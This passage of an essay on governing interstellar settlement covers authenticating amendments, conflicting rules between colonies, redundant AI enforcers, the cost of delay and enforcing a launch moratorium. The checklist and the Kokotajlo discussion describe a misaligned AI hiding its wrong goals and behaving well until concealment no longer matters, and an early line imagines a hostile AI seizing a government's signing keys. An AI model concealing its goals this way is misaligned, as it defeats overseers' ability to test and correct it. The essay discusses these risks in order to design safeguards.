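A waiting period protects against successful theft of the signing keys. Suppose a thief sends Proxima a forged repeal of the ban on superintelligence, and Earth notices three months later. Earth's cancellation travels at the same speed as the forgery, so it arrives three months later. An enforcer that waits five years before relaxing any rule would receive the cancellation in time. It should also require fresh confirmation every year, in case the thief has silenced Earth's transmitters. But a signature proves only that the sender has the keys, so if a dictator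 or a hostile AI took over the government that held them, its orders would pass every check.

### Two amendments from systems 10 light-years apart

With more than one authority, honest messages can conflict as well. Suppose the code allows each colony 10,000 advanced chips, and that assemblies at two stars, A and B, both have the right to amend it for everybody. In year 0, A raises the limit to 20,000 because its hospitals need better AI. In year 3, B lowers it to 5,000 after a frightening accident. The stars are 10 light-years apart, so neither assembly could have known what the other was doing. Two smaller colonies hear the news in a different order:

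| | Distance from A | Distance from B | Receives A's amendment | Receives B's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony C | 2 light-years | 9 light-years | Year 2 | Year 12 |
| Colony D | 9 light-years | 2 light-years | Year 9 | Year 5 |

If every enforcer obeys the message that arrived last, C ends up with a limit of 5,000 chips and D with 20,000. The two colonies will then have different laws until somebody notices, even though nobody cheated and every message arrived.

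The enforcers could obey the amendment with the later date instead. Both colonies would then settle on 5,000 chips, but C would have allowed 20,000 for the ten years before B's message reached it, which might be long enough for a breakout. An assembly could also win any dispute by putting a false date on its amendment. Even if every assembly dated its amendments honestly, the code would need a convention for ordering them, because distant events have no absolute order unless a signal could have passed between them. Travellers going from A towards B at more than 0.3c would calculate that B had voted first. Neighbouring stars move at only tens of kilometres per second, so colonies would disagree by only hours, and the code could make one star's calendar the standard.

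Waiting until no rival amendment can still be on its way is safer but slow. B could pass a conflicting amendment until it hears from A in year 10, and news of this could take until year 20 to reach A. An amendment would therefore need to wait twice the light delay between the assemblies before taking effect, or 2,000 years for assemblies 1,000 light-years apart.

A better method for AI restraint is to apply the lower limit, here 5,000 rather than 20,000, whichever message arrives first. Enforcers would apply a reduction as soon as it arrived, but an increase only after every assembly had signed it. In this example, D would adopt B's limit in year 5 and C would do so in year 12, and neither would ever have allowed 20,000. If B had not had its accident and had agreed to A's proposal on hearing of it in year 10, D could have raised its limit in year 12 and C in year 19.

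If any one assembly can lower the chip limit for all colonies, a nervous assembly, or someone who stole its keys, could cut every colony to a handful of chips, and the limit would be slow to rise again. Unless the other assemblies confirm an emergency reduction, it should therefore lapse after a fixed period and the limit should return to its earlier level. The ban on superintelligence should never lapse. Letting only a few assemblies close together amend the rules would also help, although colonies farther out would then live under rules they could not change.

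### The same enforcers everywhere, or different ones

Earth could send each colony one enforcer or three that decide by vote, and could use the same designs in every colony or vary them. The table's figures are for 1,000 colonies, assuming each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw.

| Arrangement | Chance that enforcement fails in at least one colony | Chance that it fails in all of them |
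|---|---|---|
| One design for every colony | 1% | 1% |
| A different single design in each colony | Over 99.99% | Practically zero |
| The same three designs in every colony | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three designs of its own for each colony | 26% | Practically zero |

As with single enforcers, identical designs are safer when a harm can't be defended against, and varied designs are safer when it stays local. Giving each colony its own three designs keeps the average number of failed colonies at 0.3 out of 1,000 but almost eliminates the chance of losing them all at once.

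Using the same three designs would also let engineers on Earth study each one thoroughly, which they could not do with 3,000, and repair a flaw everywhere with one message. A century after the first departure, the farthest ship, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would be 10 light-years away, and a radio correction sent then would reach it in about 11 years. Anyone able to send a correction could also send a harmful change, so corrections would need the same signatures and waiting period as amendments.

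The figures in the table are too optimistic if the designs share flaws, as separately written programs often do. If a tenth of each design's risk comes from flaws common to all three, the chance that the vote fails is about 0.12 per cent, four times the figure in the table. If half the risk is shared, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, half the risk of using one design. Different teams, training data and methods would reduce the overlap before launch. After landing, the overlap would grow again, because all three enforcers would run on chips from the colony's only factory.

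## Deciding when interstellar settlement may begin

Earth can influence a colony's rules, enforcers and equipment most easily before the ship leaves. Another century of preparation would probably improve all three, but it would also postpone whatever people hope to gain from settlement and keep everyone living around a single star for longer. Whoever designs the regime has to judge how much delay is justified and what must be in place before the first departure.

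### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes the best-known argument that delaying settlement would forgo an enormous number of potential lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster to hold about 10¹³ stars, and assumes that computers built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these assumptions, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo about 10³⁸ lives. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological people, each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. These figures count a life that never begins as a loss, which many people reject, and the computers are speculative.

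Yet Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades forfeits a minute fraction of what people could do with them, whereas extinction forfeits everything. He estimates that lowering the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (*Astronomical waste*, an encyclopaedia entry on the term, points out that many writers now use it for the cost of never expanding, although Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.)

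Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the yearly loss from cosmology. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away from us, and a signal sent today could never catch the farthest ones. The region it could still reach, which Ord calls the affectable universe, has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year each year, and because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost is

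3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. His figures for longer delays are:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

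After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. This assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that the model is well supported but not settled.

The shares hardly change for slower ships, as long as they travel at 2 per cent of the speed of light or more. But ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling at nearly the speed of light. If waiting let people raise their top speed from 10 to 11 per cent of the speed of light, they would gain a third more volume, enough to make up for a delay of a billion years. Ord (2020) had already argued in *The Precipice* that the loss of whole galaxies gives humanity no reason to rush, because only the proportion lost matters.

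A rounder guess, from an informal discussion among AI researchers, is that each year of delay costs about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, a wait of 10,000 years costs 0.001 per cent. If w is the yearly cost and Δ the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile for up to about

T = Δ / w

years, which for one percentage point comes to 10 million years, the same as Bostrom's estimate. (If success were far from certain, the limit would be longer still, since going from a 50 to a 51 per cent chance improves the prospects by a fiftieth.)

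### Assumptions that change the answer

The result depends much more on w than on any astronomical quantity. The table applies the same formula to a one-percentage-point reduction in risk under different assumptions.

| What makes waiting costly | Cost per year | Longest wait worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Receding galaxies only | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Rival aliens a billion light-years from the border | 1.5 in a billion | about 7 million years |
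| A 1% risk per century that settlement would remove | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| Discounting the future at 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| Only people alive today count, and delay costs them their lives | 3 in 400 | 16 months |
| Discounting the future at 3% a year | 3 in 100 | 4 months |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, postponing settlement by a year reduces the present value of the whole future by about 3 per cent. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually refuse to discount moral goods this way, and thinks the loss from delay would be enormous even with some discounting. Discounting would still make speed matter far more relative to safety. But someone who discounts at 3 per cent has little reason to send a ship at all, because benefits that begin after a 42-year flight to Proxima Centauri count for less than a third of their undiscounted value.

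**People alive today.** Bostrom also considers the view that only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, matter morally. He thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now living could survive long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps because medicine stops ageing. On this view, speed must be weighed against safety, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. But medicine would save those people, and it does not require interstellar settlement. A pause on AI might delay that medicine, while a ban on interstellar departures would not, so the two delays can have different lengths. Most of the impatience that people reasonably feel applies to the pause on AI.

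In a footnote, Bostrom warns that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no alien civilisation will have settled it first. Suppose one is expanding towards us at nearly the speed of light, and we would meet it a billion light-years from here if we left now. Each year of delay would move that border half a light-year closer, and we would lose about 1.5 billionths of our territory. If the border were only 100,000 light-years away, we would lose about 14 per cent by waiting 10,000 years. Nobody has found any sign of such a civilisation, though if it travelled that fast we would have little time to see it coming.

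The assumed risk of self-destruction at home should decide when settlement begins. If people face a 1 per cent chance per century of destroying themselves while they live around one star, waiting 10,000 years gives them a 63 per cent chance of never leaving. At 0.1 per cent per century the chance is still 9.5 per cent, thousands of times the loss from receding galaxies. Only part of this risk counts against waiting, because some disasters would follow the settlers and others would not spread beyond Earth, so a settlement on Mars would be enough to survive them.

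The designer can turn this into a rule to wait another century only while the expected fall in the danger of settlement exceeds the risk at home that settlement would remove over that century. Suppose that leaving today carries a 30 per cent chance of eventual catastrophe and that each century of work halves it. The first century of waiting then saves 15 percentage points, the second 7.5 and the sixth about 0.5. If the avoidable risk at home is 5 per cent per century, people should leave after two centuries. If it is 0.5 per cent, they should leave after five, and if it is 0.01 per cent, after eleven. These inputs are invented, but a wide range of values gives a wait measured in centuries. Bostrom's 10 million years is the longest delay that a safer start could be worth, not a recommended wait.

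### Proposals for using the time

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a "long reflection", in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe, would spend a long time working out what it wanted before taking irreversible steps. 80,000 Hours fears that hasty settlement would make it harder to agree on such a period or on a weapons ban.

Nobody has fixed how long the period of reflection before interstellar settlement should last. AI systems could work through arguments far faster than any ship travels, but if people insist on weighing the arguments themselves, the reflection could take a generation or more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), expects social change in a world full of fast AI assistants to run at a pace between theirs and ours. Philosophers have disagreed about ethics for thousands of years,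 so if departure had to wait for moral consensus, ships might never leave. AI restraint requires agreement on far fewer things than moral consensus would.

In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario, settlement begins only after people have a superintelligence they can trust. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the stages. The United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and, in the early 2030s, raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and set billions of AI systems at that level to work on alignment. Around 2040, when they are very sure that the alignment work has succeeded, they give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows and helps human governments plan the settlement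 of space.

Alexander does not treat 2040 as a deadline. Once trustworthy AI systems guard the most dangerous weapons, he sees much less risk in going slowly and would wait until 2100 if the systems asked for it. Before those safeguards exist, he thinks a pause can last for decades but hardly for centuries, because treaties collapse, hidden projects catch up and better chips make cheating easier. Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. His team puts the chance that governments will adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and he sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

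According to Astral Codex Ten, the group left space out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies. It covered the subject in an epilogue and a supplement instead. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* reports that the supplement considers handing out a tenth of the resources of space at once, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on. The critic likes having several rounds because people can correct the mistakes of one round before the next. But the gaps cannot keep growing tenfold, because the last tenth would then be handed out after ten billion years, when four fifths of the galaxies now reachable would be out of reach.

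The critic's other objection applies to any departure date. If people expect to keep permanently whatever they hold on a certain day, they will grab as much as they can before it and resist safety measures that might delay their reward. The supplement recognises this danger too. A regime would do better to announce conditions for departure than a date, and to make sure that being ready first earns nobody a larger share.

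Forethought suggests delaying expansion until people are near technological maturity and know what an enforcer has to prevent. This is a sensible aim but a poor test, because nobody can be sure that nothing important remains to be discovered. A civilisation near maturity might also already know how to build the worst weapons while all its people still lived around one star. Reaching that point without superintelligence could take far longer than the few centuries for which the risk at home seems tolerable.

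Another suggestion, a response to Forethought's essay, is to increase everybody's resources tenfold at a time and see what goes wrong before the next increase. By Ord's figures, humanity uses about 12 trillion watts and the Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which leaves room for 13 tenfold steps, and part of a 14th, without anybody leaving for another star. If each step took ten years to complete and assess, the trial would last about 135 years. It would show how people behave with vast resources, but it would not test the effect of being beyond anyone's reach.

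### A checklist for departure

These proposals share four requirements, which a treaty could list as conditions for the first launch.

| Condition | Who could certify it | Evidence | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI systems on board are aligned | Laboratories in rival states, each with full access | Years of monitored work, hostile testing, proofs where possible | A system behaves well until it no longer has to |
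| The parties agree on a code | Every state able to launch, and the settlers | A signed text with decided borderline cases and rules for amendment | A launching state stays outside, or two parties read one clause differently |
| The enforcers work | Inspectors who had no part in building them | Decades of service in a settlement near Earth | An enforcer passes at home and fails on its third generation of local chips |
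| Physicists know which machines could cause the worst harms | An international panel that publishes its dissents | Calculations, experiments and observations | The panel overlooks a reaction |

Alignment is the hardest condition to certify, because a system can hide its failures. Kokotajlo explains in Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI that noticed its goals were wrong might conceal this until concealment no longer mattered, so developers cannot rely on quick tests and corrections. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion fast and honest AI researchers might need only a few years. Parties that want a permanent ban on superintelligence have to certify a weaker condition, that a less capable enforcer obeys its code and can detect a forbidden project early.

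The enforcer's trial should take place on Mars. Earth's staff could agree not to intervene for eight and a half years after any alarm, as if the settlement were at Proxima. If the enforcer failed, a force from Earth could still arrive within about three years. The enforcer would also have to replace its hardware several times with chips made on Mars. The trial therefore requires a chip factory on Mars, which the regime otherwise has good reason to forbid, and inspectors would have to guard it closely.

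Physicists have a record of confident mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A panel on vacuum decay could make the same kind of error. It would also have to decide how much of its work to publish, since a complete account of how to trigger the decay would show others how to do it. The panel could certify a more limited finding, such as the minimum size of any machine able to trigger the decay, so that enforcers would know what to look for.

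All four certificates have to be correct. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, there is only an 81 per cent chance that all four are. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a chance of about 99.75 per cent for each certificate.

The treaty also needs a default in case the parties never agree. If departures become legal after a fixed period unless somebody objects, impatient states need only wait. If departures stay illegal until everyone consents, a single state can hold back the rest forever, and the frustrated states may leave without permission. The Antarctic Treaty parties chose a middle way when they banned mining in a protocol signed in 1991. From 2048, any state with a vote can call a conference to review the ban, but it stays in force until binding rules on mining are in place. A ban on departures could work the same way, with a guaranteed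 review after perhaps a century, and could stay in force until a code for settlement is in place.

### Whether the first launch can be undone

A ship is hard to recall, since one that has used most of its fuel to speed up cannot turn round. Earth could still correct the mistake by getting there first. Jordan Stone's view is that later, faster ships could overtake slow early ones. For a destination at distance d, an early ship with speed v₁ and a later one with speed v₂, the later ship arrives first if it leaves within

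d/v₁ − d/v₂

years of the first. For Proxima the results are:

| Early ship | Later ship | Time left to overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 400 years | 0.1c | about 357 years |
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 34 years |
| 0.5c | 0.99c | about 4 years |
| 0.99c | Close to the speed of light | at most 16 days |

The winning design in Project Hyperion, a 2025 competition for ships that would house several generations, would carry up to 2,400 people and take about 400 years to reach the nearest stars. If such a ship left before Earth had finished its code, Earth would have more than three centuries to finish it and send an enforcer to be there when the ship arrived. But people on Earth would have to remember the ship, still care about it and pay for the enforcer, and the passengers might not want one. Agreeing to accept an enforcer could be a condition of launch, although only the passengers' descendants would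 be asked to honour the agreement.

Ordinary settlers have a reason of their own to wait. If the speed of the best available ship rises by a fraction g each year, the traveller who arrives earliest is the one who leaves when the flight would take 1/g years. Andrew Kennedy called this the wait calculation in 2006. With speeds rising 1 per cent a year, settlers should wait until the flight takes about a century, which means waiting about 660 years if speeds start at that of Voyager 1. The calculation gives no reason to wait to people who want to get away from Earth's rules, since they care more about leaving soon than arriving soon.

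Launching small self-replicating probes is the point of no return. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which people launch many of them at once, at very high speed. The probes could soon be on their way to most of the places anyone will ever settle. Hardly anything could overtake them on the way to a nearby star. Over the 2.5 million light-years to Andromeda, a probe at 0.999c could leave almost 23,000 years after one at 0.99c and still arrive first, but if the slower probe had stopped at stars along the way, it would have copied itself at many of them. A treaty should therefore set the strictest conditions for fast self-replicating probes, and might accept a single slow ship sooner.

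Current forecasts of the first interstellar mission are vague. In 2017 engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sketched a probe that would leave for Alpha Centauri in 2069 at a tenth of the speed of light, using propulsion that did not exist. Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded plan announced in 2016 to send gram-sized probes at a fifth of the speed of light, was to launch within about a generation, but its backers had put it on hold by 2025. Both missions would only fly past and observe, and a probe that cannot stop or build anything poses no problem for AI restraint. No agency has a schedule for sending people. Writers who expect settlement this century are counting on superintelligence to design the ships, so if restraint holds, much of the pressure to leave soon would disappear.

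### The case against waiting

Some people fear that a civilisation barred from expanding will stagnate. 80,000 Hours argues that settling space would allow growth to continue for many centuries longer than on Earth, and that stagnation might make conflict more likely. However, the solar system alone leaves a lot of room for growth. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 1,050 years to reach the Sun's total output. In *AI 2040*, governments cap growth at one doubling a year, and at that pace it would take only 45 years. A long wait is therefore compatible with ordinary growth but not with explosive growth, which would make the limit on expansion a pressing grievance within a lifetime.

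The most serious objection is that whoever can stop every ship from leaving for centuries comes close to being what Bostrom calls a singleton, and the longer the wait, the more likely it becomes that someone abuses that power. Controlling departures is also not enough. *How to make the future better* warns that a country could use unclaimed resources inside the solar system to turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority while others focused on interstellar departures.

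*AI 2040* proposes spreading power by having companies in several countries reach the same level of AI together, with research open to all, according to Axios. It also calls for progress to be reversible. If the deal breaks down, governments would destroy the data centres built under it, so that nobody starts the next race with an advantage. A ban on interstellar departures could take similar precautions. The parties could limit the shipyards and launch lasers that anyone builds during the wait, and divide the solar system's resources before one party holds most of them. These measures would not stop a group of governments from abusing their power together.

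Finally, waiting postpones the safety of living in many places, which Ord gives as a reason why a civilisation might last for billions of years. *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday* (2015) extends the argument to vacuum decay. If settlers travel far enough, the expansion of space will eventually put their worlds out of one another's reach, and a bubble of vacuum decay that destroys one will usually spare the rest. Each world will still be hit by a bubble eventually, so the settlers must keep founding new worlds. The number of civilisations would have to grow eightfold about every ten billion years, the time the universe takes to double in size.

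Eightfold growth in ten billion years means that each civilisation has to found another only about once every 3.3 billion years, so a wait of a few thousand years makes no difference. The argument is a good reason to leave eventually but not to leave soon, because colonies at the nearest stars would stay within reach of the same bubble.

Leaving early helps only against disasters that would destroy every settlement around the Sun but not reach other stars. A self-sufficient Mars colony would be enough protection against smaller disasters, and vacuum decay would destroy settlements around other stars too. The main disasters that leaving early would help against are an all-out war across the solar system and a hostile AI that did not spread to other stars. People who think either is likely this century have a strong case for sending a ship early, provided its passengers do not build the same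 kind of AI when they arrive.

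## Preventing departures before the rules are agreed

A ban on departures does little unless somebody can stop a ship from leaving, so delaying settlement also requires enforcement. Enforcing a ban is easier than policing a distant colony because everything happens around one star. News from any planet reaches Earth within hours, and a force from Earth could reach Mars or Jupiter within four years. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long an interstellar launch takes to prepare and how easily the builders could hide the preparations.

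### What a launch would take

Nobody can launch an interstellar settlement today. Five spacecraft are leaving the solar system, but none could stop at another star or build anything there. The United States, China and the companies they license are the most likely to try first, because they launch most of what leaves Earth.

Beckstead, who reviewed the subject for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found no book or scientific paper arguing that settling other stars is impossible in principle. Of the four people he interviewed, only the novelist Charles Stross was pessimistic, partly because he thinks an industrial civilisation needs at least hundreds of thousands of people. Even Stross expected settlement if AI and robots became advanced enough. He estimated that accelerating a two-tonne craft to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 10¹⁸ joules, and slowing it down takes as much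 again. The total is a little over a day of humanity's present energy use, assuming no energy is wasted and the craft carries no fuel.

A heavier payload takes more energy to launch, and nobody knows how small a self-replicating probe could be. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) take 500 tonnes as the upper limit, from a 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to copy itself. They prefer 30 grams, since an acorn weighing one gram can grow into a tree. At a tenth of the speed of light, with a good fusion rocket for braking, a 500-tonne payload would need about 5 × 10²⁰ joules at launch, or ten months of humanity's energy use. A 30-gram payload would need about 9 gigawatt-hours, which a large reactor produces in nine hours. Probably nobody could build a fusion engine that small, but anyone who did could easily pass off the launch as ordinary industry.

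Armstrong and Sandberg go much further and calculate what it would take to reach every galaxy within range directly from the solar system. Electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, which would then need rockets only for braking. A Dyson sphere would convert a third of the Sun's light into electricity to power the guns, which would lose half of that electricity.

| Braking method | Speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time needed to collect the energy |
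|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The last row is for probes that rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. With 500-tonne payloads, collecting the energy would take between 750 and 11,400 years. Building the sphere would also require dismantling Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that robots starting with one square kilometre of solar panels could dismantle the planet in 31 years if they needed five years to turn each batch of rock into new collectors. They would remove most of it in the last four years.

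Armstrong and Sandberg's weakest assumption concerns dust. At 0.99c, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They leave out shielding, give each probe a front of only one square centimetre, and send 40 to every galaxy so that one survives. At the density of water, a five-kilogram probe that thin would be 50 metres long. If its front were ten times larger, the same formula would require more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy. Launches at such speeds are therefore practical only if someone finds a good way to shield the probes.

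### Why rivals would hurry

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, studies what happens when two groups from the same civilisation compete for the universe. He assumes that both can turn matter completely into energy, which nobody knows how to do, and that whoever claims a place first keeps it, because an owner could destroy its resources before an invader got them. Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and the rest into energy to launch them. The launch energy of all the probes must equal the energy available, so

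(γ − 1) × f = 1 − f, and therefore γ = 1/f and v = c × √(1 − f²)

where γ is the factor by which a clock on the probe runs slow. A group that uses half its matter for probes can launch them at 0.87c.

If a rival has twice as much matter and launches the same number of equally heavy probes, it uses only a quarter of its matter to build them, so they travel at 0.97c. They reach Proxima about six months earlier and Andromeda about 300,000 years earlier. The weaker group could match that speed by launching half as many probes, but if the stronger group sees this, it can halve its own number and still arrive first. Sandberg concludes that when each side can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources takes everything it wants.

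This holds only up to the speed that a probe can survive. Braking from 0.87c with a perfect engine takes 3.7 kilograms of probe for each kilogram that arrives, but by Sandberg's formula a fusion rocket would need about 64,000. At that speed, the thin gas between the stars would strike the probe with 46 kilowatts per square metre, over thirty times the power of sunlight at Earth. Sandberg also considers grains of 2.5 micrograms. One would shatter a 30-gram probe as strong as diamond above about 0.13c, while a five-kilogram probe could survive up to about 0.91c. Once both sides travel as fast as their probes can survive, extra resources help only by providing more probes, and the outcome of the race becomes a matter of chance.

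Under the wait calculation, rivals who expected better engines would do best to delay launching. But if everyone waited, the weaker group would be certain to lose, so Sandberg notes that it might prefer to launch early and in secret. The party most likely to break a moratorium is therefore one that is falling behind and expects to fall further. A treaty that guaranteed every party a share of what lies outside the solar system would weaken that motive.

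Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the cosmic commons* that if nobody can travel faster than light, natural selection will eventually determine how people at the frontier behave. Settlers who spend most of their resources on new launches will found more colonies than settlers who stay and enjoy what they have. If each colony in one culture founds two more per generation and each colony in another founds four, then after twenty generations the second culture will have about a million times as many colonies in its newest generation, even if they are unpleasant to live in. Forethought similarly worries that a race would favour "locust" values, which aim only to acquire and consume.

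Sandberg doubts that much would go to waste. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, so selection has many generations to act, but long-range probes could reach everything in two or three generations. After two, the faster culture in the example would lead by only sixteen colonies to four. Probes also need very little energy compared with what they reach. *Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post responding to Armstrong and Sandberg, is more pessimistic. It describes ships that refuel and copy themselves in flight, competing to go ever faster. They eject most of the matter they pass, leaving it behind them where later arrivals could hardly use it. A commenter objects that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes a great deal of energy for very little gain. It takes about 3.5 times the energy and shortens the journey by less than 1 per cent.

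The post's author adds that slower travel would make coordination much easier, because the travellers could still exchange messages with one another and with the settled areas. A speed limit on interstellar ships could thus help enforce any later agreement. Sandberg himself warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so waste could still be enormous if people left without good ground rules.

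### Who controls the Sun's energy

Jordan Stone thinks that such races would probably end before anyone left. He divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. Somebody might win control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, of the solar system through a swarm of solar collectors, or of the galaxy through early interstellar launches. He guesses that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the outcome, the second about 30 per cent and the third almost none. A party with a large swarm could stop a rival's interstellar mission by blocking the laser that propels the ship or the one meant to slow it down.

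Stone fears that a small head start could decide the second stage, because new collectors supply the power to make more. In his example, one party spends 500 million dollars to begin a swarm, and a rival that notices four years later has to spend 40 billion to catch up. The leader might pass the project off as asteroid mining, though Stone gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then only for a short time.

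One reader asked why Stone expected construction to take between 20 and 60 years, and Stone conceded that the range was a subjective opinion. The time depends almost entirely on how fast the machines multiply. An industry of a million tonnes needs 48 doublings to reach the mass of Mercury, which takes four years at one doubling a month and 48 years at one a year. Another reader thought that growth on Earth might give somebody a decisive lead without moving into space. A third pointed out that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that a programme larger than Apollo would be hard to keep secret.

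The last objection favors enforcers, at least early on. But Stone's argument also gives them reason for caution, because a body with enough power in space to block every departure could end up controlling the Sun's energy.

### What a moratorium would prohibit

The treaty first has to define an interstellar launch. Speed alone is a poor test, because anything moving faster than about 42 kilometres per second at Earth's distance from the Sun will escape the solar system unless something slows it, including harmless probes such as New Horizons. The parties could instead prohibit anything from leaving the solar system carrying people, equipment that can copy itself, or an AI able to direct such equipment. Scientific probes could launch after an inspection.

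The ban also needs an outer border. Otherwise settlers could move from comet to comet in short hops, none of which looked like a launch, until they were a light-year or more from the Sun. If the border were 1,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, everyone inside would be within six light-days of the Sun.

| Stage | What inspectors could see | Duration | What enforcers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
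| Building a launcher | Huge mirrors, magnets and power plants | Years | Inspect it, cut off supplies, disable it |
| Making fuel | Plants for fusion fuel or antimatter | Months to years | Count the fuel and seal it |
| Preparing the payload | Trials of machines that copy themselves | Years | Remove the copying equipment |
| Departure | Bright exhaust or a powerful beam | Minutes to months | Switch off the beam, or fire on the ship |
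| Cruise | Almost nothing | Decades or longer | Get to the destination first |

These durations are estimates, since nobody has done any of this. Once a rocket has departed, very little time remains to act. If Stross's two-tonne craft took a year to reach a tenth of the speed of light, it would be moving at about 575 kilometres per second after one week, several times faster than any spacecraft has flown. Its engine would need at least 28 gigawatts. If a tenth of that power emerged as visible light, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile could photograph the ship at Neptune's distance. No existing missile could catch it.

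Laser launches leave even less time to stop a departure. Breakthrough Starshot's plan called for a laser array of about 100 gigawatts that would bring a gram-sized probe to full speed within minutes, so the treaty would have to control the array itself. Beckstead notes that somebody could turn the energy for an interstellar launch into a weapon, which gives governments another reason to agree to this.

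The state that licenses the launch should act first, since it can send police to the company. If that state is the violator, a joint inspectorate would need the authority to stop a launch without waiting for a vote. Because a wrongly delayed ship can still leave later but a departed one can't be called back, the treaty could allow a halt of, say, a year on modest evidence. It could require a much higher standard of proof for destroying anything. Crawford points out that Daniel Deudney, who opposes settling space, wants more use of space technology to monitor arms-control agreements. Satellites used for that could also watch for launchers.

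### A slow, quiet probe

A group could avoid all these signs by leaving slowly. For example, it could hide a self-replicating machine in a one-tonne scientific craft and send it towards Proxima at 100 kilometres per second. The craft would need less than 2 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and no large laser or long burn, and it would arrive after about 12,700 years.

A temporary moratorium can still work if inspectors miss such a probe, because a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could leave more than 12,000 years later and still arrive first. Enforcers would not need to know where the probe was heading. Beckstead counts only 59 known star systems within 20 light-years, and a guard could wait in each. A permanent ban, however, would also stop the guards from leaving, so the probe would reach an unguarded system. Inspectors would therefore have to search every departing craft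 for as long as the ban lasted.

Small probes at moderate speed are harder to stop. Earth would have only decades to overtake a 30-gram probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and its builders could launch thousands in different directions. In the discussion under *Hidden universal expansion*, a post about aliens, a commenter warns that quiet, very fast probes sent in all directions are hard to stop. The post argues that escaping ships might never be caught and could develop new technology on the way. The best protection is to prevent anyone from developing the payload, since a machine that can land on an asteroid and build an industry unaided needs very capable AI.

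### Is this easier than restraining AI on Earth?

For now, a moratorium on launches would be much easier to enforce than AI restraint. A forbidden AI project might need only a few thousand chips in one building, and its breakout time might be weeks. A 500-tonne probe requires a launcher that would strain the world's energy supply, and few organisations could attempt to build one. Enforcing a launch moratorium also wouldn't require inspecting software or distinguishing harmless computing from dangerous computing.

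That advantage would shrink as the economy grew. If energy use rose by 3 per cent a year, in about 230 years the launch that now takes ten months of humanity's energy would take less than eight hours' worth. By then, launchers might be ordinary freight equipment, and thousands of companies might own ships able to leave. A moratorium lasting centuries would have to rely more and more on searching payloads.

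The ban on launches also depends on AI restraint. If somebody broke the agreement on Earth and built a superintelligence, it might design a probe small enough to evade the inspectors. AI restraint depends on the launch ban too, because a group that escaped with the equipment to make its own chips would be beyond the reach of enforcement within a few decades.

*A Brief Chat on World Government* objects that enforcing even a ban on settling Mars would take a world government. This is probably too strong for the near term, since a handful of states control nearly all large rockets and could enforce a treaty among themselves. The objection is more convincing for a later century in which many settlements have their own shipyards.

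### Interim rules for space resources

While the ban lasts, companies will want to mine asteroids and build solar power stations, and few rules govern either activity. American law has let companies own what they mine in space since 2015. The Outer Space Treaty does not expressly limit how much sunlight anyone may collect.

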